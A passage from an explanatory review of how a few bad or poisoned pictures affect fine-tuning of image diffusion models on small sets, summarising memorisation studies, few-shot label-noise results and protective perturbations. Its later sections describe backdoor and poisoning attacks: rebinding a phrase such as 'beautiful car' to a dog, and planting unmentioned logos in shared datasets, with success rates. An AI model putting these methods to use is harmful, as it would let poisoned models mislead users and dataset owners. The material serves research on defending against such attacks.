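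If the conjecture applies to fine-tuning, a set's robustness to bad samples would depend on the ratio N/n, whatever the set's absolute size. A good base model lowers n, which should make the same set more robust, but people respond to a low n by collecting fewer pictures. If a model needs about four photographs to learn a dog and the owner has five, the ratio is close to 1, and the set can tolerate about one poisoned photograph or none. Fifty pictures of a style that takes fifty to learn would be no safer, while fifty pictures of the dog might tolerate around ten poisoned ones.

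Those figures are only orders of magnitude, because the conjecture does not specify the constant in front of N/n, and it is unclear what would count as the right answer for a generated picture. Ruiz and colleagues got a recognisable corgi from a single photograph, so n could be 1, but taken literally that would let a set of five photographs tolerate five poisoned ones, which is absurd. The majority vote does not help the dog owner either, because splitting five photographs among several models would leave each with one or two. The limit, like the results of attack studies, describes the worst case and does not predict the effect of accidental faults.

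## Training studies of when a small set is memorised

A model that reproduces its training pictures will reproduce the bad ones too. Diffusion training leads to this if nothing stops it, because the network with the lowest possible loss on a finite set generates only the pictures in that set. A model that has not reached this point can still generate new pictures of the same kind, and a single watermark may have little effect on it. The influence of the dog owner's fifth photograph therefore depends partly on how soon the model starts copying, which several groups have measured for sets of different sizes.

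### Good pictures first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale celebrity faces, each 32 pixels wide. Their main model had 4 million weights. They trained most models for at least 2 million steps, using gradient descent with momentum, and paused at 40 points in each run to generate 10,000 faces. They judged quality by FID, a standard measure of the distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones. They counted a generated face as a copy if the nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

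The quality of the generated pictures levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies of training faces appeared after about 300 steps per face in the set, so the number of steps before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the set. With 1,024 faces, none of the pictures generated at 190,000 steps was a copy, but 47.2% of those generated at 1.62 million steps were.

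A user who stops training between those two points can get pictures that are both good and new. If the set is small enough, copying starts before the pictures are any good, so there is no such stopping point. This happens below roughly 330 faces (100,000 divided by 300). That threshold stayed about the same for models with 1 million to 16 million weights, because larger models reached both points sooner. Above a second, higher threshold, which depends on the model, the set is too large for the model to memorise however long it trains.

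Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found a similar lower limit with artificial strings that follow a simple grammar. Their model needed about 4,096 strings to learn the rules. With 256, the model's output became grammatical only as the model began to copy the training set.

The figure of 330 does not apply to fine-tuning. Bonnaire and colleagues' models had to learn what a face is, while Stable Diffusion can already draw a dog, so it may produce good pictures much sooner, and the window may open at a much smaller set size. Their test for copying also compares only whole pictures, so a new face with a copied watermark would count as new.

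### More than a matter of repetition

The obvious explanation for the delay is that each picture comes up less often in a larger set. At a fixed batch size, "300 steps per face" means that each face comes up the same number of times in every set, so those runs are consistent with this explanation.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested it by training on sets of 128 to 512 faces with the whole set in every batch. Each face then gets exactly one exposure per step, whatever the size of the set. If exposures alone decided the matter, copying would start at the same step in all the runs. Instead, the onset was still proportional to the size of the set. The 300-step rule gives these approximate values:

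| Faces in the set | Faces per batch | Step at which copying starts | Exposures per face by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 128 | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| 512 | 512 | 153,600 | 153,600 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 307,200 | 153,600 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 1,228,800 | 153,600 |

A face in the set of 512 needs four times as many exposures to be memorised as one in the set of 128, because its share of each full batch is a quarter as large. As in the toy model of a feature found only in the bad samples, memorisation depends on the number of steps divided by the size of the set.

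The more frequent repetition of each picture therefore does not fully explain why small sets are risky. Considering repetition alone still gives the right answer for a dog owner who trains on one photograph at a time: a larger set delays copying only if the owner does not lengthen the run to match.

Favero and colleagues offer an explanation of why copying takes so long to learn. Consider a picture with very little noise left in it. A network that fits the training set perfectly would pull this picture towards the nearest training picture, while a network that has learned only the general pattern would not. The two differ mainly in a small region around each training picture, and each of the P regions carries only 1/P of the training signal. For a simplified type of model called kernel regression, Favero and colleagues show that the time needed to learn these local pulls is at least of the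 order of

P / σ^ν

where σ is the noise level and ν depends on the type of model. The time needed to learn the general pattern does not depend on P. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same separation for a two-layer network whose first layer stays frozen. The formula also suggests that the finest details of a single picture, which matter only when σ is small, come last. Neither derivation covers a full-sized image generator, so the case for the linear law rests mainly on experiments.

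### Further tests of the linear law

Favero and colleagues trained models with about half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10. The onset of copying was again roughly proportional to the size of the set. They fitted this relationship on sets of up to 2,048 pictures, and its prediction of the onset for 16,384 pictures was off by 12%. The relationship also held for a text diffusion model trained on 64 to 1,024 short passages.

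In their one test on fine-tuning, they trained Stable Diffusion v2.1 further on subsets of up to 8,192 captioned pictures from the LAION collection. The point at which the loss on unseen pictures began to rise was again proportional to the size of the set. For the set of 8,192, they chose step 8,192 as the stopping point. By step 262,144, the similarity between generated pictures and their nearest training pictures had doubled.

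That stopping point is one step per picture, compared with 300 steps per face in the experiments on small models. The methods differ in almost every respect, including the optimiser and the sign used to mark the onset of memorisation. Loss on unseen pictures starts to rise before the first copies appear. The number of steps before onset may generally grow in proportion to the number of pictures, but the number of steps per picture varies between setups. At one step per picture, the dog owner would stop after five steps, which is far too few. This fine-tuning test also used thousands of unrelated pictures, each with its own caption, whereas DreamBooth ties a handful of pictures to one name.

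Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the linear law on CIFAR-10, with models of 3 million to 201 million weights. They also found that copying, once it had started, spread more slowly in larger sets. But their results on batch size conflict with the other two studies. When they increased the batch size from 16 to 128, copying began after proportionally fewer steps, so its onset tracked the number of exposures. Favero and colleagues report that copying begins at about the same step from small batches to full ones, and conclude that the onset depends on the number of steps.

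If a user raises the batch size from one picture to four, copying starts after the same number of steps on Favero and colleagues' account, but after a quarter as many on Marion and Wu's. The optimiser may be part of the reason for the disagreement. Marion and Wu used Adam, while the full-batch test on faces used plain gradient descent with momentum. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, and Adam then takes larger effective steps in the directions on which the samples agree. This explanation is a guess, and a rough calculation suggests that it would account for only part of the difference. Since most people train diffusion models with Adam, it seems safer to assume that larger batches do make copying start in fewer steps. All three studies agree on the effect of set size at a fixed batch size.

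### The corruption stage

In *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (KDD 2026) studied a situation much closer to the dog owner's. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DreamBooth on small sets of pictures of different sizes and tracked the DINO similarity between the output and the training pictures. The similarity rose quickly, fell as noisy patterns appeared in the generated pictures, then rose again. Wu and colleagues call the noisy period the corruption stage. By the end of the second rise, the model could generate only copies of its training pictures.

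With more training pictures, the corruption stage came later and was milder. But in a separate experiment on faces, training ran for 250 steps per picture, so larger sets got longer runs, and their corruption was generally worse. Perhaps the onset comes later with a larger set, but not proportionally later, so the extra steps exceed the delay. DreamBooth runs are usually about this long, at 200 to 250 steps per picture.

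Their explanation starts from a single training picture x′. Suppose the fine-tuned network treats clean pictures as following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around x′, with standard deviation σ₁. Given a noisy picture x, its best guess at the clean original is

guess = x′ + [√a · σ₁² / (a · σ₁² + 1 − a)] · (x − √a · x′)

where a is close to 1 for light noise, as before. If σ₁ is zero, the guess is always the training picture. If σ₁ is very large, the guess is x/√a, which is the noisy picture rescaled with all its noise still in it. After 1,000 steps on one picture, Wu and colleagues estimate σ₁ at about 4.8. For a = 0.9, that puts the factor in square brackets at 99.5% of its maximum, so nearly all of the stray noise survives. As training continues, σ₁ shrinks, and the noise gives way to copies.

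The original model avoids this problem because it has learned a very wide range of pictures. In the simplified account, x′ is the learned picture closest to the noisy input, so the last bracket is close to zero. Fine-tuning limits x′ to the few pictures in the reference set. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the networks a blank, noise-free input. The original model left it almost unchanged, while models fine-tuned on one or five pictures turned it into something close to one of those pictures. This result fits the account, but Wu and colleagues call the account heuristic, and they estimated σ₁ from the behaviour of the fine-tuned networks, which the account is meant to explain.

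Wu and colleagues' remedy is a Bayesian neural network. Each weight they treat this way has a mean and a spread, and training draws a random value for it at every step, which makes it harder to fit a few pictures exactly. The model then generates pictures using only the means. On 30 sets of four to six pictures of objects, DINO similarity rose from 0.614 to 0.633 with DreamBooth and from 0.542 to 0.618 with LoRA. On 30 sets of five faces, it rose from 0.642 to 0.696 with DreamBooth but only from 0.602 to 0.604 with LoRA. They also asked 101 people to compare pictures. For typical DreamBooth output, 71.3% of the choices on image quality were for pictures made with the remedy, but choices on likeness to the subject were evenly split. Training took about 19% longer with the remedy.

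All these reference pictures were clean, so it is unknown whether the remedy also weakens the effect of a bad one. The higher DINO scores are little evidence that it does, because they measure likeness to the training pictures, possibly including their flaws.

Because of the corruption stage, a user whose model produces noisy pictures may wrongly suspect a bad photograph when the cause is the length of training. An experiment with bad images in a very small set therefore needs a comparison run of the same length on clean images.

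Marion and Wu saw something similar in models trained from scratch. Output quality fell in the middle of training and then recovered, whether they measured it against training pictures or unseen ones. They could not explain the dip and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger picture collection. The dip may or may not have the same cause.

### Typical pictures come first

The linear law gives one onset of memorisation for a whole set, but a model does not memorise every picture at the same time. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings from a grammar in which some rules were much more common than others. They recorded when each training string first appeared in the output, and found that the rarer a string's parts were, the later it appeared.

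With 10,000 celebrity faces, the model again copied typical faces first. They estimated how typical each face was from 40 yes-or-no labels that come with the collection, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". A run on 1,000 faces gave the same result and reached 98% memorisation.

A plausible reason is that the gradients from similar pictures teach the same features, so a model learns a typical picture partly from the others but an odd picture mostly from its own gradients. If so, a model would learn a watermark early if it recurs across many pictures, but later than the rest of the set if it appears in only one. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models memorised duplicates sooner, which supports the usual advice to remove near-duplicates.

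Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite contrary evidence from several studies of language models, which found that rare or atypical texts were over-represented among those memorised. Outliers also tend to have large gradients, which should make a model learn them faster. The experiments on strings and faces are more direct evidence for diffusion models, but a face with an unusual combination of labels is still a good training picture, since none of the 40 labels stands for a fault such as a watermark.

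A feature also can't easily be rare in a very small set. Anything that appears in one of five photographs has a share of 20%, which would make it fairly common in a collection of 10,000 faces. A bad photograph can also look much like the good ones. If it shows the neighbour's dog, which is the same breed as the owner's, the four good photographs would help the model learn most of it.

Before the models in these experiments started copying, they went through a phase of producing common features too often and rare ones too seldom. This phase lasted longer in smaller models. A flaw that affects half the training set might therefore appear in more than half of the generated pictures during this phase, even though none of them is a copy.

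### Early stopping and the bad photograph

Early stopping means ending training before the model starts copying its training pictures. The usual signal is that the loss on pictures held out of training starts to rise while the loss on the training pictures keeps falling.

Favero and colleagues trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces, with no face in common, and had both generate pictures from the same random noise. The two models produced nearly identical pictures until they began to copy their training images. After that, each model's pictures became more like its own training set. Since exchanging all 2,048 faces made so little difference before copying began, one bad face in a set this large should make even less, provided that training stops before then. This is an inference, since neither set contained a deliberate fault.

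Early stopping would not remove a flaw that is common throughout the set. The two sets of faces came from the same collection. If a fifth of the faces in both had carried a watermark, both models would presumably have learned to draw watermarks before any copying began, because watermarks would have been part of the general pattern. Stopping slightly too late could make this worse, since the model may by then have started to exaggerate common features. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, the held-out loss generally rose before this exaggeration began, but so shortly before that a user who saves the model only occasionally could have no saved version from between the two.

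With five photographs, it is hard to tell when to stop training. Holding one back to measure the loss removes a fifth of the training set, and the measurement then rests on a single picture. There may also be no point at which the model has learned the dog and nothing of the watermark. The model should learn the dog faster, because the dog appears in all five photographs and the watermark in only one, but the difference is limited. In the toy model, with a learning rate of 0.01 and one photograph per step, a feature in all five photographs is 87% learned after 200 steps, and a feature in only one is already 33% learned. Stopping then would weaken the watermark without removing it.

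Most owners will instead judge by eye when to stop training, which is risky because of the corruption stage. Stopping before the noise appears probably gives the best chance of a model that reproduces the dog with little of the watermark, although none of these studies tested that. An owner who sees the noise and keeps training until the pictures look clean again may end up with a model that copies all five photographs, including the watermarked one.

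## Experiments with a few bad images in a very small set

The most direct way to test the claim is to add bad pictures to a small set one at a time and measure the effect on the model. The clearest figures come from classifiers, which only label what is in a picture. Experiments with image generators are closer to the dog owner's case, but their results are harder to interpret.

### One wrong label in five

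Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave classifiers many small tasks. In each task, the classifier gets five labelled pictures of each of five new classes and then has to sort unseen pictures into those classes. This is called a 5-way, 5-shot task, with five classes (ways) and five labelled pictures per class (shots). Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Liang and colleagues replaced one, two or three of the five pictures in every class with pictures from the other four classes but kept the original labels, so 5, 10 or 15 of the 25 labels were wrong.

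Like a fine-tuned generator, these classifiers build on earlier training. A network already trained on plentiful data from other classes converts each picture into a list of numbers, called its features. ProtoNet, a popular method, averages the features of the five pictures in a class to get a prototype, then assigns each new picture to the class with the nearest prototype. Because the prototype is a mean, it behaves like θ in the first toy model. One wrong picture in five moves it a fifth of the way from the mean of the four good pictures towards the wrong one.

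The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over 10,000 tasks from MiniImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

| Method | No wrong labels | One in five | Two in five | Three in five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoNet | 68.27 | 62.43 | 51.41 | 38.33 |
| Baseline++ | 67.91 | 61.87 | 51.87 | 38.36 |
| Matching Networks | 62.16 | 56.21 | 46.18 | 34.66 |
| Linear classifier | 66.65 | 58.41 | 47.23 | 34.04 |
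| MAML | 63.25 | 53.28 | 42.58 | 31.01 |
| Single nearest picture | 55.91 | 47.27 | 38.68 | 29.20 |
| ProtoNet after removal of the wrong pictures | 68.18 | 66.08 | 62.60 | 56.89 |

One wrong label in five lowers ProtoNet's accuracy by 5.8 points. Part of that loss comes from having one fewer good picture. With the wrong picture removed and only four left, accuracy is 66.08% (last row), so the missing good picture accounts for about 2.2 points and the presence of the bad one for about 3.7. A second wrong label lowers accuracy by another 11 points, almost twice as much as the first.

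MAML is the method closest to fine-tuning. It prepares a network on many small tasks so that a few gradient steps on the labelled pictures can adapt it to a new one. MAML loses 10 points with the first wrong label, and the linear classifier, which also has to fit weights to the labelled pictures, loses 8.2. Fine-tuning may therefore be more vulnerable to wrong labels than ProtoNet is. However, MAML used its own network while the other methods shared one, so some of the difference between MAML and the others may come from the network.

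### Three, five and ten pictures per class

Liang and colleagues repeated the test with three and with ten labelled pictures per class. These are ProtoNet's accuracies with a single wrong label in each class:

| Pictures per class | All labels right | One wrong | Wrong picture removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 62.54 | 48.78 | 56.89 |
| 5 | 68.27 | 62.43 | 66.08 |
| 10 | 73.65 | 71.80 | 72.78 |

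The loss from one wrong label falls from 13.8 points to 5.8 and then to 1.9 as the set grows, which supports the claim that one sample matters more in a smaller set. The loss also falls faster than the share of wrong pictures: going from three pictures to ten cuts the share by a factor of 3.3 and the loss by a factor of more than seven. At every size, removing the wrong picture was better than keeping it, even when that left only two pictures.

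The ten-picture runs also help to separate the effect of the share of wrong labels from the effect of their number. Two wrong labels cause a loss of 16.9 points in a class of five but only 4.5 in a class of ten, so the number alone predicts the loss poorly. The losses are much closer when the share is equal. With 20% wrong labels, ProtoNet loses 5.8 points at five pictures per class and 4.5 at ten, and with 40% it loses 16.9 and 14.1. The first toy model predicts this pattern for a feature on which clean samples counteract bad ones, as they do here because every correctly labelled picture pulls the prototype back.

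The effect on accuracy also depends on which classes the wrong pictures come from. With two wrong pictures in a class of five, ProtoNet's accuracy was 51.41% when they came at random from the other four classes, as in the results above. It was 47.77% when both came from the same other class, and 57.07% when they came from classes outside the task. Liang and colleagues explain that pictures from one other class all move the prototype towards that class, while unrelated pictures often move it in directions that do not affect the choice between the five classes. By the same reasoning, two photographs with the same watermark would probably do more harm than two with unrelated faults.

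### Averages that resist outliers

If the plain mean is the weakness, combining the pictures differently might help. Liang and colleagues first tried a median, the point with the smallest total distance to the five pictures. Each picture then has almost the same pull on the prototype however far away it is, much as clipping limits each sample's gradient. They also tried weighted means that give less weight to pictures unlike the others in their class.

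With one wrong label in five, the median raised ProtoNet's accuracy by only 0.8 points and the best weighted mean by only 1.0. Correctly labeled pictures of the same class can differ a great deal, so a mislabeled one may not stand out much among five. The weighting also has to be chosen carefully, because one setting raised accuracy by 2.2 points with one wrong label in three but lowered it by 2.2 points with one in ten and by 2.5 points with ten correct labels.

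TraNFS, the method the paper proposes, did better with a learned rule. It uses a small transformer to compare all the labelled pictures and reduce the weight of those that seem out of place. With one wrong label in five, it reached 65.08% accuracy, a point below the accuracy after perfect removal. With two, it reached 56.65%, compared with ProtoNet's 51.41%. Most of the advantage came from including wrong labels in the training tasks, since a version trained only on correct labels scored 63.56% with one wrong label and 52.85% with two.

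In their usual form, DreamBooth and LoRA have no step that compares one photograph with the rest, so the person who chooses the photographs has to compare them.

### Why a generator may react differently

A classifier outputs one of five labels, so a bad picture can shift a prototype without changing any answers, as long as the right prototype remains the nearest. A generator has to produce every part of a picture, so even a small learned fault could be visible. For example, a watermark on a correctly labelled photograph might spoil a generator's output without affecting a classifier's accuracy.

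A generator, however, can learn several kinds of picture under the same caption and produce each of them some of the time, rather than reducing the set to one average. The classifiers also have to choose between classes, which makes a picture from the wrong class especially harmful, whereas a model of one dog has no competing classes in its reference set. ProtoNet averages each labelled picture once, while a DreamBooth run trains on each one hundreds of times. The classification results are good evidence that one sample matters more in a smaller set, but the owner cannot use them to predict how many generated pictures one bad photograph would spoil.

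### Mixed sets of four portraits

Le and colleagues protect portraits by adding faint noise, called a perturbation, that deliberately makes them bad training samples. Forty people judged groups of six pictures generated by the trained models. On average, they found 4.72 good pictures per group when the models were trained on clean portraits, but only 0.42 when all four portraits in the training set were perturbed.

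Le and colleagues also tested what happens if a stranger obtains some clean portraits of the same person. They kept the training set at four images and varied how many were clean, repeating this for 50 people from a collection of face photographs. Each trained model generated 30 pictures for each of two prompts. Each cell below gives the figure for the prompt used in training, "a photo of sks person", followed by the figure for a new prompt, "a dslr portrait of sks person".

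| Perturbed and clean portraits | No face detected | Likeness to the person | Face quality | BRISQUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 0 | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 36.42 / 39.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.51 | 35.53 / 34.01 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 28.99 / 26.13 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.08 / 0.27 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 18.92 / 15.55 |
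| 0 and 4 | 0.07 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.48 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 15.61 / 9.64 |

The first column is the fraction of generated pictures in which a face detector found no face. Likeness uses a face recognition network to compare the detected faces with the person's clean portraits. BRISQUE is a general measure of picture quality, and higher scores are worse.

Perturbing three of the four portraits clearly spoiled the result on every measure. Perturbing two did partial damage. Le and colleagues describe the protection as still effective with two, which is fair for overall picture quality but overstates how well identity was protected. With the training prompt, the detector still found a face in 71% of the pictures, and the likeness had fallen only from 0.63 to 0.53.

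One perturbed portrait had little effect, even though it made up a quarter of the set and, with these settings, was used at least 250 times in training. If a quarter of the outputs had been as bad as those from a fully perturbed set, the detector would have failed on about 21% of the pictures for the training prompt, but it failed on 8%. With three perturbed portraits, the same calculation gives 49%, and the measured rate was 50%. On each of the eight scores, the first perturbed portrait caused at most about a fifth of the damage that four caused.

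This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which every bad sample does harm in proportion to its share. But it is reassuring about only one kind of fault. The perturbations are faint, and three clean portraits show the same face without them. A visible logo might be easier to learn, and none of the four measures is designed to detect one. The experiment also didn't include a run on the three clean portraits alone, so it cannot show whether removing the perturbed one would have helped, as it did for the classifiers.

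### The text encoder

A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, and a separate network that uses those numbers while it removes noise from the picture. Le and colleagues trained both, but many users train only the second network. Song, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Anti-Reference* that Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC, an improved version of it, give much less protection in that case.

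If Song and colleagues are right, the mixed-set results apply mainly to one way of running DreamBooth, and a model with a frozen text encoder might tolerate two or even three perturbed portraits. But their evidence is thin, since they give example pictures without scores, and they were promoting a rival method. Their own measurements also seem to conflict with their claim. In their main comparison, which kept the text encoder frozen, SimAC still cut the likeness of DreamBooth's output from 0.287 to 0.051, and only their own method cut it further.

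Those numbers have a weakness too, because the models had not learned the faces very well even without any protection. The unprotected likeness of 0.287 was less than half of what Le and colleagues got from clean portraits. For LoRA it was only 0.085, which left little likeness for a perturbation to remove.

Results for other training methods also suggest that perturbed pictures can do harm even when the text encoder is not trained, although training it may well make the damage worse. When Le and colleagues used Textual Inversion, which leaves the text encoder frozen, on fully perturbed sets, the likeness fell from 0.50 to 0.12. With LoRA, it fell from 0.52 to 0.23.

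### Where perturbations act in Textual Inversion

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied how this harm arises. They took five pictures of each of ten objects and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one object at a time for 5,000 steps, using one picture per step, so each picture was used 1,000 times. They measured how closely the output resembled the object with DINOv2, a newer version of the measure that Ruiz and colleagues used for DreamBooth. The average score was 0.44 after training on clean pictures and 0.18 across six kinds of perturbation, each applied to all five pictures.

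To see what the new word had come to represent, the researchers replaced its embedding with those of random words and mapped where in the picture the network's noise estimate changed. The changes were concentrated on the object after training on clean pictures, but scattered over the whole picture after training on perturbed ones, especially at low to moderate noise levels.

This happens because of how the loss behaves at different noise levels. When a picture has almost no noise, the network cannot recover the noise, so it estimates nearly zero whatever the prompt is. When a picture is nearly all noise, the network can return its input as the estimate. The word makes little difference in either case, so the word's gradient is close to zero. Most of the learning happens at noise levels in between, towards the lower end. The perturbations come from the same kind of loss, so they are strongest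 there too. To check this, Styborski and colleagues trained only at the higher noise levels. For one of the strongest perturbations, the likeness rose from 0.10 to 0.21, which supports the explanation but is still less than half the score on clean pictures.

Their measurements of the loss also suggest how accidental faults affect training. With clean pictures, training reduced the error on the object but changed it little in the surroundings. Styborski and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward features that the training pictures share. A stray item in the background of one photograph should then have little effect on the word, while a sofa that appears behind the dog in all five could become part of what the word represents. With perturbed pictures, the error fell by the same proportion inside and outside the object, because the perturbation covers the whole frame.

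They also tried LoRA, at rank 4 with the text encoder frozen, and describe the perturbations as moderately effective against it. This fits a middle position in the text-encoder dispute, although Anti-DreamBooth's own perturbation was not among the six they tested. The choice of base model can matter more. They made all the perturbations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and most had no effect on SDXL, a larger model in the same family. They were unsure why. Other researchers have developed ways to remove such perturbations before training, so the protection they give a portrait may not last.

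### Rebinding an ordinary phrase

An attacker could use DreamBooth or Textual Inversion to tie an ordinary phrase to the wrong subject. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on four to six pictures of one object with a caption that named something else. In one case, the phrase "beautiful car" then produced images of a particular dog.

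Huang and colleagues compared two ways of giving the phrase "beautiful car" a new meaning. Textual Inversion adds the phrase to the model's vocabulary as a new entry with no earlier meaning. DreamBooth keeps the existing entries for "beautiful" and "car", so training has to work against what those words already mean. To measure the attack success rate, they generated 100 pictures per prompt and used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with words, to classify each as closer to the named class or the substituted one.

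Attacks using the captions "[V] car" and "[V] fridge" with five different substituted objects succeeded 99 to 100% of the time with Textual Inversion and 44 to 100% with DreamBooth. An earlier backdoor method, which needed hundreds of picture and caption pairs, reached 69.4%. After training on "beautiful car", the Textual Inversion models still drew ordinary cars and dogs. DreamBooth disrupted ordinary prompts far more. For the prompt "a photo of backpack", CLIP recognised a backpack in 98% of the original model's pictures but in an average of only 9% of those from the DreamBooth models.

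The attacker in this scenario controls the whole training run and then publishes the model. Every picture in the set is meant to teach the wrong association, and no clean picture contradicts it. The high success rates therefore show how few pictures can change what a phrase means, but not how many bad pictures an otherwise clean set can contain before the model learns the wrong association.

### From one wrong subject to six

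A further experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to that question. They kept the set at six pictures and raised the number of dog pictures from one to six. When the caption was "[V] car", the remaining pictures showed cars, which the original model had generated. With one dog picture in six, the trained models drew a dog at most 1% of the time. The other success rates were:

| Method and caption | 2 dogs | 3 dogs | 4 dogs | 5 dogs | 6 dogs |
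| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | 1% | 75% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | 2% | 49% | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 2% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 77% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 1% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a third of the training images show dogs, an ideally trained generator would draw a dog in a third of its images. These models did so in 1 or 2%. Too few exposures can't fully explain the gap, because with the reported settings, training used each image about 100 times under DreamBooth and more than 1,300 times under Textual Inversion. A more likely explanation for Textual Inversion is that the embedding of a single word cannot easily represent a car most of the time and a dog occasionally, so it ends up representing the car.

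Under DreamBooth, the base model's knowledge of the word "car" probably adds to its resistance to the bad images. When four of the six training images showed dogs, the caption "[V] fridge" produced a dog every time, but "[V] car" produced one only 3% of the time. A threshold measured with one caption may therefore be useless for another. Each figure is based on only 100 generated pictures.

A dog picture captioned "[V] car" also has a bad caption, so the result is mildly reassuring for someone who puts the wrong class name on one picture in six. It is less reassuring for a dog owner who includes one photograph of the neighbour's dog among five. "Dog" is the right word for both animals, so the base model's knowledge of the word does not help counteract the bad photograph, and only the four good ones do. The model could also blend the two animals, producing the right dog with the other's markings.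 CLIP would classify that picture as a dog and miss the fault.

Both Le and colleagues and Huang and colleagues varied the number of bad pictures one at a time, but neither group tested a flaw that usually gets into a set by accident, such as a watermark on an otherwise good photograph. Their low figures for a single bad picture may not apply to such flaws, because a model draws a car instead of the dog but can draw the right dog and a watermark together. Measuring the effect would require training on five photographs of the same dog with none, one, two and more of them watermarked, keeping the number of steps fixed, and counting the watermarks in the output.

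## Experiments with poisoned style and concept data sets

People who want to teach a model a style often download a ready-made collection of pictures, which may be too large to check one by one. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the pictures contain a logo that doesn't belong there. Apart from the logo, the pictures are good and their captions are correct, so this test resembles the case of a stray watermark more closely than the experiments with four to six pictures do.

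### A logo in a shared data set

In one scenario, a company wants exposure for its new logo. Someone adds the logo to some of the images in a popular data set and uploads the altered copy to a data-sharing site. A user downloads it, doesn't notice the logo, and fine-tunes a model on it. When the user asks the model for a backpack on a sunny hill, the backpack has the logo on it. No caption in the data set mentions the logo, and the prompt doesn't need a special word to make it appear.

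In their first demonstration of the effect, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that didn't mention it. When they gave the model plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture it generated.

If the captions named the toy, training could tie the toy to that word, with little effect on other prompts. Because they don't, the network can lower its training loss only by making the toy more likely whatever the caption is. Jang and colleagues compare this to DreamBooth models that pick up a recurring background.

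The toy was in all the training pictures, so none of them trained the model to leave it out. In a mixed set, every picture without the logo trains the model to omit it. Heavy noise hides whether a logo is present, so the network's best estimate depends on how common logos are among training pictures with similar captions. As in the watermark example, an ideally trained model would therefore reproduce the share of pictures with logos in its training set.

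### Results for a quarter, half and all of the pictures

Jang and colleagues used two data sets. One had 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and represented the large, high-quality collections that people use to improve a model in general. The other had 78 tarot cards in a single drawing style. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for SDXL at rank 128, for 20 epochs on the large set and 50 on the small one. They then generated 100 pictures with each adapter, using new prompts that did not mention a logo, and used an automatic detector to check for the logo. The table shows the percentage of pictures with the logo, averaged over eight invented logos.

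| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney set (3,000) | Tarot set (78) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 10.50 | 14.25 |
| 50% | 25.63 | 21.25 |
| 100% | 45.00 | 39.68 |

The logo appeared in the output about half as often as in the training pictures, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the logo's share of the training pictures grew. In the sets of six pictures, by contrast, a model trained on four cars and two dogs almost never drew a dog. A logo can appear in the same picture as a backpack, whereas a dog has to take the place of the car.

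The number of logo pictures mattered much less than their share of the data set. At each share, the Midjourney set had 38 times as many logo pictures as the tarot set, and training showed them to the model 15 times as often in total, yet the two success rates never differed by more than a factor of 1.4. This fits the first toy model, but it is only one comparison, and the two sets also differ in content.

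Jang and colleagues generated four pictures after each epoch and checked them for the logo. With 25% of the training pictures poisoned, the logo first appeared after an average of 28 epochs on the Midjourney set, or 84,000 uses of a training picture, and after 82 epochs on the smaller tarot set, or about 6,400 uses. If the batch size and learning rate were the same, the tarot set needed about one-thirteenth as much training.

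The detector can miss heavily stylised logos, and human reviewers confirmed only 85% of the logos it reported. The experiment also provides no results for trigger-free shares below 25%, where most accidental faults in a set of this size would lie.

### Whether anyone would notice

A user would see little sign of the poisoning in the fine-tuned model's output. On the Midjourney set, the CLIP score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.314 to 0.313. On the tarot set, similarity to the intended style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

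The altered training pictures were also close to the originals. On a CLIP similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.970 for the Midjourney set and 0.967 for the tarot set. Pictures with a logo of similar size pasted on at random scored 0.935 and 0.946.

In a human study, each reviewer looked at 25 altered and 25 original pictures one at a time, knowing that some had been manipulated, and decided which were fit for training. Jang and colleagues report that reviewers caught few of the altered pictures but easily spotted pasted logos. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can examine pictures, flagged the altered ones slightly more often than people did, but wrongly flagged originals almost as often. The test somewhat favoured the attack, because Jang and colleagues had preferred complex pictures, where a logo is easier to hide, and dropped those in which it looked unrealistic.

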